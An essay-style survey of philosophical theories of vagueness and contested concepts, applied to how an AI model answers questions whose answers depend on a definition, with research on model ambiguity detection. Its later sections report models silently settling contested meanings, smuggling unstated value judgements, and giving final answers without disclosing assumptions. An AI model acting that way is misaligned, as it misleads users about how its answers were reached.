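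Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, explains the shift by what happens in the speaker's mind. Raffman imagines 50 patches of colour running from red to orange, each just noticeably different from the next. Someone who judges two neighbours as a pair sees both as red, but can put them in different categories when judging them one at a time. The sorites argument seems convincing because we test each step by comparing neighbours. On this account, how the speaker is disposed to judge at a given moment fixes the boundary, so two people in the same conversation can have different boundaries. Åkerman's *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words* reports that Raffman has since given up the idea that vagueness is a form of context-sensitivity.

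### Fara on interests

Delia Graff Fara, writing as Delia Graff, gave the best-known account based on purposes. In *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000), she asks how many grains of coffee are enough for someone called Smith. One grain never makes the difference if Smith wants a cup of coffee, but it can if Smith is using the grains to tip a finely calibrated balance. So we can't say whether "enough for Smith's purposes" has a blurred boundary until we know what those purposes are.

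Graff extends this to other vague words. "That car is expensive" means that it costs significantly more than is typical, and whether a difference is significant depends on people's interests as well as on its size. The word can therefore express the same property each time and still apply to different things. A casting agent looking for someone to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, might tell an actor that he isn't bald enough. The next day, when casting Mikhail Gorbachev, the agent might tell the same actor that he is bald. In both cases the agent means bald for a man.

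Speakers aren't completely free to draw the line where it suits their interests. Clear cases stay clear, and two things whose similarity is obvious to the speakers have to fall on the same side. If two men in an airport are almost the same height and somebody asks whether they are tall, we can't say that one is and the other isn't. But a teacher who splits a class into two basketball teams by height can truly say that the tall pupils are on the A team. The shortest of them may be barely taller than the tallest pupil on the B team, but nobody is comparing those two. Graff uses this to explain why we never find the boundary in a sorites series. It "can never be where we are looking", because looking at two neighbours makes their similarity obvious.

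### A labour historian and a police planner

Suppose a labour historian and a police planner each ask how many protests there were in year 2. The historian is studying how people pressed demands together and has good reason to include strikes and small gatherings, which gives 113. The planner wants to know how often officers had to close roads for a march, so only the 75 large marches matter. If the askers' interests help settle what "protest" applies to, each person's figure can be the correct answer to their question.

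A more modest possible explanation is that "protest" covers the same events for both of them, and the planner is tacitly asking only about protests that needed road closures. People often restrict their questions this way, as when someone asks whether everybody has arrived and means everybody on the guest list. This explanation fits the planner, who might readily agree that the small gatherings were protests too, but not somebody who thinks that a strike is not a protest at all. The assistant can give the planner the same reply on either explanation.

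The *purpose rule* follows from these theories. The assistant should infer a standard from what the user wants the answer for, state it, keep to it, and say so if the standard changes. The purpose matters because it may affect which answer is true. The assistant should state the standard because a user can't accept or reject a definition without seeing it. Lewis observes that a phrase such as "in view of what custom requires" applies to later sentences until further notice. "Counting large marches only" should work the same way, so the assistant doesn't need to repeat it with every figure.

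Keeping to the standard matters because ordinary reasoning fails if the standard shifts. Åkerman gives the example of someone who says "Book 1 is red", then "Book 2 is red", and concludes that both are. If the boundary of "red" moved between the first two remarks, each could be true and the conclusion false. Similarly, an assistant using the log might report 110 protests in year 1 under definition A, and later 101 in year 2 under definition B. Each figure is correct under its definition, but the user will conclude that protests fell by 9, when they rose by 3 under A and by 21 under B.

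Lewis offers a precedent for the last part of the rule, changing the standard openly. In his story, "the cat" refers first to one cat, then to another, then to the first again. Listeners can follow it, but Lewis admits it is confusing and advises against relying too heavily on accommodation. If the planner later asks about picket lines, the assistant should say "Now including strikes, 87" rather than just give a larger number.

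The rule must also limit which interests qualify. Graff calls the question of whose interests matter "delicate" and mostly sets it aside. A mayor who wants the total to look small has an interest in the answer, but wanting a small total isn't a purpose the count could serve. The assistant should ask what the mayor needs to find out, and choose a definition that would be equally suitable if the figure were embarrassing.

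### Do experiments show the boundary moving?

Contextualists predict that people will classify cases in the middle of a series differently on different occasions. Researchers have tested this by changing the order in which people see the cases. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Out of the blue* describes an experiment that Raffman ran with two psychologists from Ohio State University. The three showed people a series of coloured patches running from clear blue to clear green, and asked them to classify each one as blue, green or borderline.

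The results showed *hysteresis*, the tendency of a system to stay in a state once it has entered it. In a hypothetical series where patch 1 is clearly blue and patch 20 clearly green, someone who starts from the blue end might still call patch 11 blue, but might call it green if they start from the green end. Raffman's later paper *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* reports that only the order of the patches varied. It also reports the opposite pattern, called enhanced contrast, in which people drop the first category early.

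Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, ran two studies with coloured squares near the border between green and blue and the border between yellow and orange. They were looking for hysteresis, but their main finding was the reverse, enhanced contrast. It appeared both when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no to a single name. It did not appear when people matched colours without naming them, which suggests that the effect has more to do with applying words than with seeing colours.

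People also differ in how they draw a word's boundary. In *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, Huang found that participants stopped applying a word at different points in the borderline area of a graded series. Their verdict on a borderline item also varied with how closely it resembled the clear cases on either side. According to work by Raffman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

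These findings show that judgements change, but not that the truth changes with them. If a thermometer read 20 degrees while warming up and 21 while cooling down in the same room, we would conclude that it was unreliable. In a review of Shapiro's book *Vagueness in Context*, Eklund (2006) argues similarly that speakers may judge a borderline case differently on different occasions without being correct each time. Shapiro and Raffman reply that competent judgements help to make borderline sentences true. Eklund thinks this confuses two claims. Speakers' judgements help determine what the word "bald" applies to, but whether Harry is bald depends on his hair.

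Åkerman adds that a judgement can be acceptable without being true. Someone who has to put every patch in one of two categories will classify the middle ones without good grounds, and we wouldn't call that person incompetent. The direction of the effect is also awkward for contextualists. If earlier verdicts set the standard for later ones, we would expect hysteresis, but Égré and colleagues mainly found the opposite. Contextualists can accommodate both patterns because they allow the speaker to switch anywhere in the borderline area, but then neither pattern is much evidence for the theory.

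The drift is still a good practical reason to keep to one standard. Someone who sorts 200 events from largest to smallest may draw the line at a different size from someone who starts with the smallest. Writing down a threshold first avoids the problem, whichever theory of vagueness is right.

### Rebuilding the sorites in a fixed context

If vagueness comes from shifts in context, it should disappear when the context can't shift. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, argues against both ordinary contextualism and Graff's version of it. One of Stanley's arguments, which Åkerman sets out, relies on a comparison with words like "you". "John likes you, and Bill does too" can't mean that John and Bill like different people, even if the speaker turns to face somebody else halfway through. The sentence "The first man is tall, and if he is, the second is too, and if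 he is, the third is too" can be continued down a long line of men. If "tall" depends on context in the way "you" does, it must keep one interpretation throughout, yet the reasoning in the sentence is as tempting as ever.

Some contextualists reply that vague words are an exception to the rule about "too". Others say that the context changes which things the word applies to without changing the sentence's content, so the rule isn't relevant. Revising the argument to describe the first man as tall "relative to the current standings of the relevant contextual factors" avoids both replies. Contextualists can answer that this phrase is itself vague and so doesn't fix the context. Åkerman and Greenough (2010), in *Hold the context fixed, vagueness still remains*, sketch two further kinds of contextualism that they think escape the simple form of the objection. One of these combines contextualism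 with epistemicism.

Eklund's version of the problem is harder to answer. Some series are short enough to take in at a glance, such as the natural numbers "much smaller than 10", so it is hard to claim that our attention moves the boundary as we go along. Even if a speaker never looks at the boundary, a linguist can ask what the word applies to in that speaker's context, and a sharp answer seems as implausible as before. Contextualists explain well why people don't notice a boundary, but they have much less to say about what the boundary is like.

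The purpose rule has the same limitation. An assistant that knows what the user wants may know whether to count strikes but still not know how small a gathering to count.

### Are the historian and the planner talking past each other?

The historian reports 113 protests and the planner reports 75. If "protest" applies to different events in the two reports, they don't contradict each other. Similarly, Lewis points out that "It is morning", said in the morning, doesn't contradict "It is afternoon", said in the afternoon. That seems right for two separate reports, but it seems wrong if the historian says "The dockers' strike was a protest" and the planner, in the same room, replies "No, it wasn't."

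Eklund explains that, on Shapiro's theory, either each remark changes the context so that both are true and the speakers don't really disagree, or neither remark changes it. The second option fits Lewis's account better, because accommodation works only if nobody objects. Here both speakers object, so the shared score stays as it was. Lewis also allows that two debaters may try to move the score in opposite directions, so the historian and the planner can disagree about which standard to adopt even if they dispute no fact about the strike.

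In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane bases a rival theory on this kind of choice. He holds that someone unsure whether a borderline case is tall is literally undecided about where to draw the line, and that assertions express plans as well as beliefs about the world. Rosanna Keefe has raised related objections to Shapiro. *Vagueness and Context* replies that her objections would also show that "tall" doesn't depend on the comparison group, and Keefe accepts that it does.

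An assistant that sees both reports can explain that the historian counted all three kinds of event, while the planner counted only the large marches. This explanation may not settle which events deserve the name.

### When one message is all the assistant has

Many questions to assistants lack the history that conversations in the philosophical literature usually have. A user may type only "How many protests were there in year 2?", which provides very little context for applying the purpose rule.

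Sometimes the user has a purpose that the assistant doesn't know. The planner knows what the figure is for, and on Graff's account that purpose may already affect which answer is correct. The assistant is missing an ordinary fact about the user, and it can look for clues. A column heading, an earlier question or a request to put the number in a staffing rota reveals a lot about the figure's purpose.

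In other cases the user has no particular purpose for the assistant to infer. Lewis gives an example of how a standard can start out unsettled. A story that begins "The beggars came to town" places the narrator's viewpoint somewhere in town, but nowhere in particular. "All of them came to the square" then places it in the square. An assistant that replies "Counting all three kinds of event, 113" can likewise settle something the question left open, and the user is free to object.

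Sweeney suggests a version of contextualism that depends even less on what was said earlier in the conversation. Sweeney objects that contextualists need a reason to believe in these hidden shifts besides the fact that they would solve the sorites paradox, and proposes that speakers may be free to judge a case either way within a single context. The assistant could then choose a definition in its first reply, but it would have to disclose the choice because the user might have chosen differently.

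### How the purpose rule compares with the flat-answer rule

Under both rules, the assistant should give a plain yes, whoever is asking, when every acceptable definition makes the answer yes. The rules differ more when the definitions disagree and the assistant knows something about the user.

| Question about year 2 | Flat-answer rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 protests? (anyone) | Yes | Yes |
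| More than 100? (the planner) | It depends on the definition | No, there were 75 large marches |
| How many? (the historian) | Between 75 and 113 | 113, including strikes and small gatherings |
| How many? (purpose unknown) | Between 75 and 113 | A figure under a stated definition |

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a supervaluationist can let the context decide which definitions are acceptable. Kyburg and Morreau (2000) built a formal model that combines accommodation with a supervaluationist account of vague words. In the log example, suppose the planner has made it clear that small gatherings don't matter but hasn't mentioned picket lines. That leaves definitions C and D, which both give fewer than 100, so the assistant can answer the planner's question with a plain no. But if the planner asks whether protests increased, the count rises under C and falls under D, so the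 assistant still has to mention that the answer depends on whether strikes count.

Lewis's account and the flat-answer rule still conflict over what counts as "true enough". Protests increased on three of the four definitions, and in a casual conversation Lewis might let the assistant say "protests increased" without qualification. The flat-answer rule forbids this, and it is the better guide here because, as with degrees of truth, the fraction depends on how somebody drew up the list of definitions. The assistant also often can't tell whether the user is chatting or writing a report.

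Choosing a theory of vagueness doesn't settle how much freedom the assistant should have. Silk (2019), in *Theories of vagueness and theories of law*, similarly argues that a theory of what is true in borderline cases doesn't determine how much discretion judges have in deciding them. The assistant's freedom should depend largely on what happens when it misreads the user. If it takes the planner for a historian, the purpose rule produces 113 when the planner needed 75. The flat-answer rule would have avoided that error by giving a range, but the planner can't fill in a rota with a range. If the answer is "113, including strikes and small gatherings", the planner can see the mistake and ask for the marches alone.

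## Disputes about what a word should mean

Suppose the city plans to publish an official register of protests and puts the labour historian and the police planner on the committee that compiles it. Both have read the log, know what the register is for, and aren't missing any facts, but they still argue about whether the dockers' strike belongs in it. They can't each keep the one that suits their own work, because the register has to use a single definition of "protest".

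Landrum discusses a similar question, whether the champion racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. The disagreement is about what the word "athlete" should cover, and it can matter a great deal if people treat something differently once it has the label.

### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

Some of these disputes never end, and Gallie (1956) tries to explain why in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is in oils or tempera normally agree on what the words mean, and somebody can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may be disagreeing about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie argues that disputes about the proper use of "art", "democracy" and "social justice" are bound to continue, but that people can still conduct them rationally.

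Gallie's model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. One team relies on the speed of its bowling, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. The game has no scoring system and no judges. The champions are whoever plays best, and each team's supporters believe theirs does. They are arguing about both who the champions are and what makes a champion.

Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The first five define it, and the last two distinguish it from a confusion between two concepts that share a word.

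1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that it credits something as a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank its parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement is open: it can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
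6. All sides derive the concept from an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that competition between the rival uses helps to sustain or develop the original achievement.

Some people think democracy is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Others emphasise every citizen's equal chance to reach high office, or continuous participation in political life. People who value all three can still rank them differently. The exemplar here is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie is less confident that democracy meets the seventh condition, and wonders whether competing uses of the word inflame conflicts more than they improve politics.

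Gallie argues that the teams can reasonably use the same word, even if a critic would say they are playing different games, because they all learned by imitating the same earlier players and merely give different weight to different features of that play. This also explains how an argument can be rational when no general principle settles which use is best. Gallie imagines a wavering supporter who sees a rival team perform brilliantly and changes sides. Loyal supporters stay, but the performance still has force for them because they recognise that their own team now has something to match. An assistant can report arguments of this kind, which is more useful than reporting only that people disagree.

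Gallie's theory doesn't cover every contested category. People who call an attack terrorism aren't crediting anyone with a valued achievement, so "terrorism" fails his first condition as written. The theory still explains why people disagree about the word, because terrorism has several parts that they rank differently, including the political aim, the choice of victims and the intention to frighten. It is much less clear that they share an exemplar.

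### Arguing about a word by using it

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how people can argue about a word without saying so. For example, Oscar and Callie taste a chili they are cooking together. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be right by their own threshold for "spicy". But cooks usually stop adding spice once they agree that a chili is spicy, so the choice of threshold affects how much they add. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which speakers use a word to press a view about how people should use it.

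Oscar and Callie are negotiating a threshold because they have no established one to report. In other cases, a standard already exists and a speaker can report it. Suppose a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host points across the room and says "Feynman is tall." The visitor can already see Feynman's height, but learns something about how "tall" is used locally.

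Many philosophers have assumed that two people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words. Plunkett and Sundell argue that the two people only need to accept conflicting things, which they may convey without literally stating them. Oscar accepts that the cooks should use "spicy" in a way that covers the chili, and Callie accepts that they shouldn't. Contextualists can explain the historian and the planner's argument over the dockers' strike in the same way.

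The stakes are higher in Plunkett and Sundell's example of waterboarding. One speaker calls it torture, following a United Nations definition that covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. The other denies this, following a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Each may be right by their own definition, but which definition is better for deciding how to treat prisoners is still a substantive question. An assistant that says only "it depends on the definition" leaves out that question, which is what the two were arguing about.

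Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, agrees that some disputes about values are metalinguistic, but thinks this account gets the justification backwards when it bases the best use of a word on its existing social role. It does seem more natural to say that people want "torture" to cover waterboarding because of what waterboarding does to a prisoner. Plunkett and Sundell can accept part of this, since they distinguish the topic of a dispute from the reason for having it. For example, a couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car together. People who argue about a definition usually care about something else too, and it helps to find out what that is.

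### Chalmers's elimination test

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal, roughly, when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. William James gave the example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

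People often can't define their own words this neatly, so Chalmers suggests a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with its undisputed synonyms and related forms.
2. Try to restate the disagreement, or part of it, without the word.
3. See what is left. If the parties still disagree about something other than language, they can argue about that instead. If nothing is left, the dispute was probably verbal. If the restatement depends on another doubtful word, bar that one too and repeat the test.

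Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet and stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything about Pluto they still disagree about.

The restatement has to be part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, settling it either way should lead reasonable people to agree on the original question too, but not by telling them how to use the barred word. Two people might settle whether Pluto is a planet by agreeing that astronomers should use their terms in whatever way is most useful to science, but they would be deciding how to use the word "planet" without discovering anything about Pluto.

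For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. The register committee could use "protest-1" for a definition that includes strikes and "protest-2" for one that excludes them. The historian and the planner can then ask whether they disagree about anything that falls under either definition. If they don't, but still argue about which one is really protest, Chalmers thinks little depends on the answer unless they are interested in the word itself. They would do better to ask what they want to use the category for and which definition suits that use.

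The test can fail when a language has no other words for the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word, barring it would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement, even if they had one. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. Overlooking the importance of a verbal dispute is a more common mistake. The meaning of a word can matter in laws and contracts, and calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" can change how a community regards it. In a Monty Python sketch that Chalmers mentions, a customer who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. His dispute with the man he paid may be about the word "argument", but the word's meaning determines whether he is getting what he paid for.

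### What the classification is wanted for

*Disguised Queries*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, gives similar advice. A factory worker has to sort blue egg-shaped objects, called bleggs, from red cubes, called rubes. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, and the rest contain palladium, the metal found in rubes. What the worker should call an ordinary-looking blegg that contains palladium depends on the purpose of sorting it. Someone who wants the metal should put it in the rube bin. Someone who wants to predict whether it will glow in the dark should treat it as a blegg, because almost all bleggs glow, whichever metal they contain.

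Yudkowsky concludes that "Is it a blegg?" can stand in for different questions on different occasions, and that if it stood in for none, nobody would have a reason to care about the answer. The worker should find out which question matters and answer that one. A dictionary won't help, because changing the definition of a word doesn't change what is inside the object.

This advice works best when the underlying question is a prediction, and is harder to follow when the label has consequences. If the government taxed bleggs, the factory's accountant would need to know whether an object counted as one for tax purposes, even after somebody had tested its metal and checked whether it glowed in the dark.

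### Was the assassination terrorism?

Suppose a gunman kills a finance minister outside a theatre to stop a tax bill. The gunman harms nobody else and issues no statement. The theatre has to close for two weeks, and its insurance policy excludes losses caused by terrorism. The insurer says the killing was terrorism, by which it means violence intended to change government policy. The theatre's owner uses the word for violence intended to frighten the wider public, and says the killing wasn't terrorism.

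If a user asks whether the killing was terrorism, an assistant can say that it was under the insurer's definition and apparently wasn't under the owner's. Without using "terrorism" or "terrorist", it can also state as fact that the gunman killed a minister to stop a bill, since nobody disputes that. If it then tries to restate the disagreement without those words, what is left to disagree about depends on why the user asked.

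| What is left without the word | What the assistant can answer |
|---|---|
| Did the gunman also mean to frighten the public? | What the evidence suggests about the motive |
| Is another attack likely? | A forecast based on the gunman's aims and contacts |
| Should political killings carry longer sentences than other murders? | The arguments on each side, including those that opponents take seriously |
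| Does the insurer have to pay? | How the policy defines the excluded losses, or how courts have read similar clauses |
| Nothing | A description of the killing, and a remark that only the word is in dispute |

The insurance question shows a limit of the test, because the word "terrorism" stays in the contract even if the assistant stops using it. The assistant can still replace the general question of what counts as terrorism with the question of what this clause covers. If the policy defines terrorism as violence intended to influence a government, the exclusion seems to apply, and the assistant should say so even to an owner who thinks the definition is far too broad. The owner can accept that answer and still object when a newspaper calls the gunman a terrorist.

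If the policy doesn't define the word, choosing a definition may decide who bears the loss, so a silent guess would be especially misleading.

### When a model settles the meaning

A US court faced a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, report that the model answered yes to some prompts and no to others, with a tidy explanation. Critics of such experiments usually question whether a model can reliably find the correct answer, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues also question whether a correct answer exists. A judge would ordinarily compare several definitions and give public reasons for choosing one, which others could then criticise or appeal against.

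Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a model meets a word with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the ways people usually argue about and justify meanings. They count vagueness as a kind of ambiguity. Halterman and Keith worried about silent failure because researchers would get labels based on a definition they hadn't chosen. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would still object if every model chose the same definition, because the agreement would make a contested choice look like the only possible reading.

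Three of the harms they describe bear directly on how an assistant answers. One is the loss of alternatives. A user who asks what privacy means might get an answer about control over personal information and never learn that other people think of privacy as freedom from surveillance. The difference matters in practice, because a school that films its pupils but lets them delete the footage gives them some control but little freedom from surveillance.

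Another harm is a hidden value judgement, which they call normative smuggling. For example, a manager gives a model a stack of CVs and asks who is most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or the ability to work with a team. The model may pick some of these indicators without saying so and name a candidate. The manager may then think the assessment is objective, when it depends on priorities the manager never chose.

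They also worry that decisions about what words mean are shifting to the companies that design and deploy AI models. Judges, legislators and journalists have to defend their interpretations in public, but these companies mostly don't. In an extreme example, news reports said that Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive political topics.

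Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument with examples, but they don't measure how often these harms occur or how far an assistant could prevent them by stating its definition. Stating it would probably help with some harms more than others. If the assistant says "I took 'qualified' to mean years of relevant experience", the manager can see the value judgement and object to it, but doesn't learn what the alternatives were. Stating the definition also does little about the shift in authority, because a few companies would still choose the definition that most people see first.

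Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that a model must often choose one interpretation of a word to be useful, and they consider this a problem only when it leads to one of the harms they describe. A parent who wants an appropriate film for this evening needs a title rather than a survey of theories of childhood.

### Which definitions deserve a place?

An assistant that mentions every definition to avoid these harms can mislead people in another way. For example, "Waterboarding is torture under the United Nations definition but not under the Justice Department's" makes the two definitions sound equally authoritative. The United Nations definition comes from an international treaty, while the Justice Department's came from a government that was deciding what its own interrogators could do, and the department later abandoned it.

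If an assistant accepted bad definitions, anyone who disliked an answer could also get rid of it by inventing one. Under each of definitions A to D, there were more than 50 protests in year 2. Suppose the mayor's office proposes definition E, which counts only marches that closed the city centre for a whole day, and only 4 of the 75 large marches did so. If the assistant adds E to the list, it can no longer say without qualification that there were more than 50 protests.

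Fine's theory already excludes E, because a precisification must keep all the clear cases and E drops 71 large marches. But people who defend a self-serving definition may deny that the cases it drops were clear, so an assistant needs positive reasons to include a definition. There are four good ones.

*Legal force* matters most when the user wants to know what a law, a contract or an official rule requires. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. The law's definition applied, even if ChatGPT or the librarians might have preferred another. A legal definition takes priority only where the law applies and for the purposes it covers. It can't settle whether the law is fair, or whether a government defined a crime narrowly to protect itself.

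*Expert use* is a good guide to technical questions. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. For a question about the animal's biology, the zoologists' classification is more useful than the narrator's. When experts use several definitions, like the four definitions of protest that Halterman and Keith compare, the answer should include more than one.

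*Common use* is a sensible default for everyday questions, because a user who doesn't specify what a word means probably expects the assistant to use it as other people do. But how people use a word is an empirical question, and a model's impression of it can be unreliable, as the answers about the trampoline show.

A definition that hardly anyone else uses, such as one that counts only marches that closed a road, can be justified if it fits the user's purpose. Under this rule, a mayor's wish for a low count doesn't justify a definition.

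A definition should have at least one of these grounds, and which one matters most depends on what the user will do with the answer. The theatre owner needs the definition in the insurance policy, even if criminologists have a better one. Gallie's fifth condition suggests also checking whether people who reject a definition can still see a reason for it. The planner can see why the historian counts strikes, since strikers press a demand together. It is hard to see why anyone outside the mayor's office would adopt E.

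Leaving out a definition is also a decision about meaning, so the worry about authority applies here too. Some definitions that nearly everybody accepts began as minority views, and most people once thought it absurd to define marriage to include same-sex couples. An assistant should be willing to explain an unusual definition and use it if the user asks. It should also say who uses the definition and for what, so that the user doesn't mistake a proposal from the mayor's office for the way researchers count protests.

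## Noticing that an answer depends on a definition

Being able to choose good definitions only helps an assistant that notices when the definition matters. A system can check whether an answer depends on a definition by asking a model whether the question is ambiguous, by having the model answer several times and comparing the answers, or by swapping one definition for another and seeing whether the answer changes. Most of the evidence on the first two methods comes from one set of questions, which contains few disputes like the one about strikes.

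### What the AmbigQA questions are like

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. If a question had several answers, the workers rewrote it once for each. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out became one question about the London premiere and another about the cinema release 12 days later. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one answer, although earlier tests had assumed that each question had a single correct answer.

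Min and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 items by the source of the ambiguity. The shares add up to more than 100% because an item can have several sources.

| What is unclear | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | The season in which two *Grey's Anatomy* characters marry (informally in season 5, legally in season 7) |
| Which property | 27% | The number of episodes in a season of *Seven Deadly Sins* (25, or 26 with a bonus episode) |
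| Which person or thing | 23% | Career sacks by Clay Matthews (two American football players have that name) |
| Which type of answer | 16% | Who sings a song (the group or its lead singer) |
| Which time | 13% | When the new season of *Family Guy* comes out |
| Which part of a double question | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement |

Most people who ask about Clay Matthews have one of the two players in mind. Only the first two examples come close to a dispute about a category, because they depend on whether an informal marriage counts as getting married and whether a bonus episode counts as an episode. Another AmbigQA question asks whether a red bell pepper is a fruit or a vegetable, which botanists and cooks answer differently. The breakdown has no heading for vague words or contested categories, so it doesn't show how common such questions are.

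A model that does well on AmbigQA can detect that two players are called Clay Matthews, but may still miss that some people would leave strikes out of a count of protests. Testing it on more datasets may not help much. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) point out that many popular alternatives add little independent evidence because they derive from AmbigQA or from the collection of Google questions behind it.

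### Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, randomly sampled 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. They asked ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Separately, without mentioning ambiguity, they asked the models to answer the same questions and recorded how often each model asked the user to clarify. The table shows results for six of the models when they were given no retrieved Wikipedia passages.

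| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Unambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The last column supports the claim that models don't show it, but the middle column weakens the claim that they recognise it. Qwen2.5-14B called ambiguous and unambiguous questions ambiguous at almost the same rate, so its verdict barely helped distinguish them. Even GPT-4o, which flagged four-fifths of the ambiguous questions, also flagged most of the unambiguous ones.

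Some of those apparent mistakes may be errors in the dataset. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) found that AmbigQA sometimes misses valid readings and marks some questions as ambiguous only because a worker changed the question. For example, workers rewrote a question about the latest iPhone software as questions about the software released in 2014, 2016 and 2017. Min and colleagues also noted that ambiguity is often apparent only after some research, so a model that judges the wording alone will miss some of it.

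Supplying the research didn't reliably help, though. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o became much better at recognising unambiguous questions, but the share of ambiguous ones it recognised fell from 80.3% to 62.4%. They suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. An assistant given a complete event log might make the same mistake.

Asking for an overall impression also works poorly for vague rules. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 university speech policies, from platitudes to precise legal tests, and had 30 American adults apply each one to 20 real campus controversies. They scored each case by how much people disagreed. If *x* is the average verdict, from 0 (everyone thinks the policy forbids the speech) to 1 (everyone thinks it allows it), the score is 4*x*(1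 − *x*). The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the average verdict is 0.5. A policy's ambiguity is its average score over the cases.

When Dong and colleagues asked a model to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7, its ratings tracked the human scores only weakly. Telling it to imagine difficult cases and likely disagreements didn't fix this. It did better when it played different people and judged the actual cases one by one, reaching a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. That correlation is moderate and comes from a single subject area, but it suggests that a model should work through specific cases rather than rely on how vague a text sounds.

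### Models that answer anyway

In Su and Cardie's test, all ten models asked for clarification on fewer than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Claude Haiku asked most often, but slightly more often on the unambiguous questions (5.4%) than on the ambiguous ones (4.9%). Adding Wikipedia passages reduced most of these rates. Su and Cardie think training may be responsible, since it rewards answers that people rate as helpful, but they didn't test this.

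Their results don't show how often the models guessed silently, because the model that judged the responses, GPT-5-nano, recorded only whether each one refused, asked a question or gave an answer. It had no category for an answer that stated its assumption or covered several readings. If a model answered "Merry Clayton sang on the record and Lisa Fischer on the tour" to a question about the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", the judge would record a plain answer, although the user could see both readings. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests AI agents that write research reports, uses a more suitable scheme that separates agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing.

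All ten of Su and Cardie's models date from 2025 or earlier. (The two Claude models are listed as version 3.5 in the main text but version 4.5 in an appendix table.) Newer models show some of the same behaviour. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models on AmbigQA and other datasets, with a simulated user who could answer their questions. Nobody told the models that the queries were ambiguous. They tended to answer in the first turn, and often assumed the wrong reading.

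*Ambig-DS* (2026) comes closest to testing whether newer systems tell users about the ambiguities they notice. It gave data-science agents tasks that left out something important, such as which column to predict. Some agents mentioned the omission in their reasoning or code. But in at least 96% of its runs, each model gave a final answer without telling the user that the choice was an assumption they could change.

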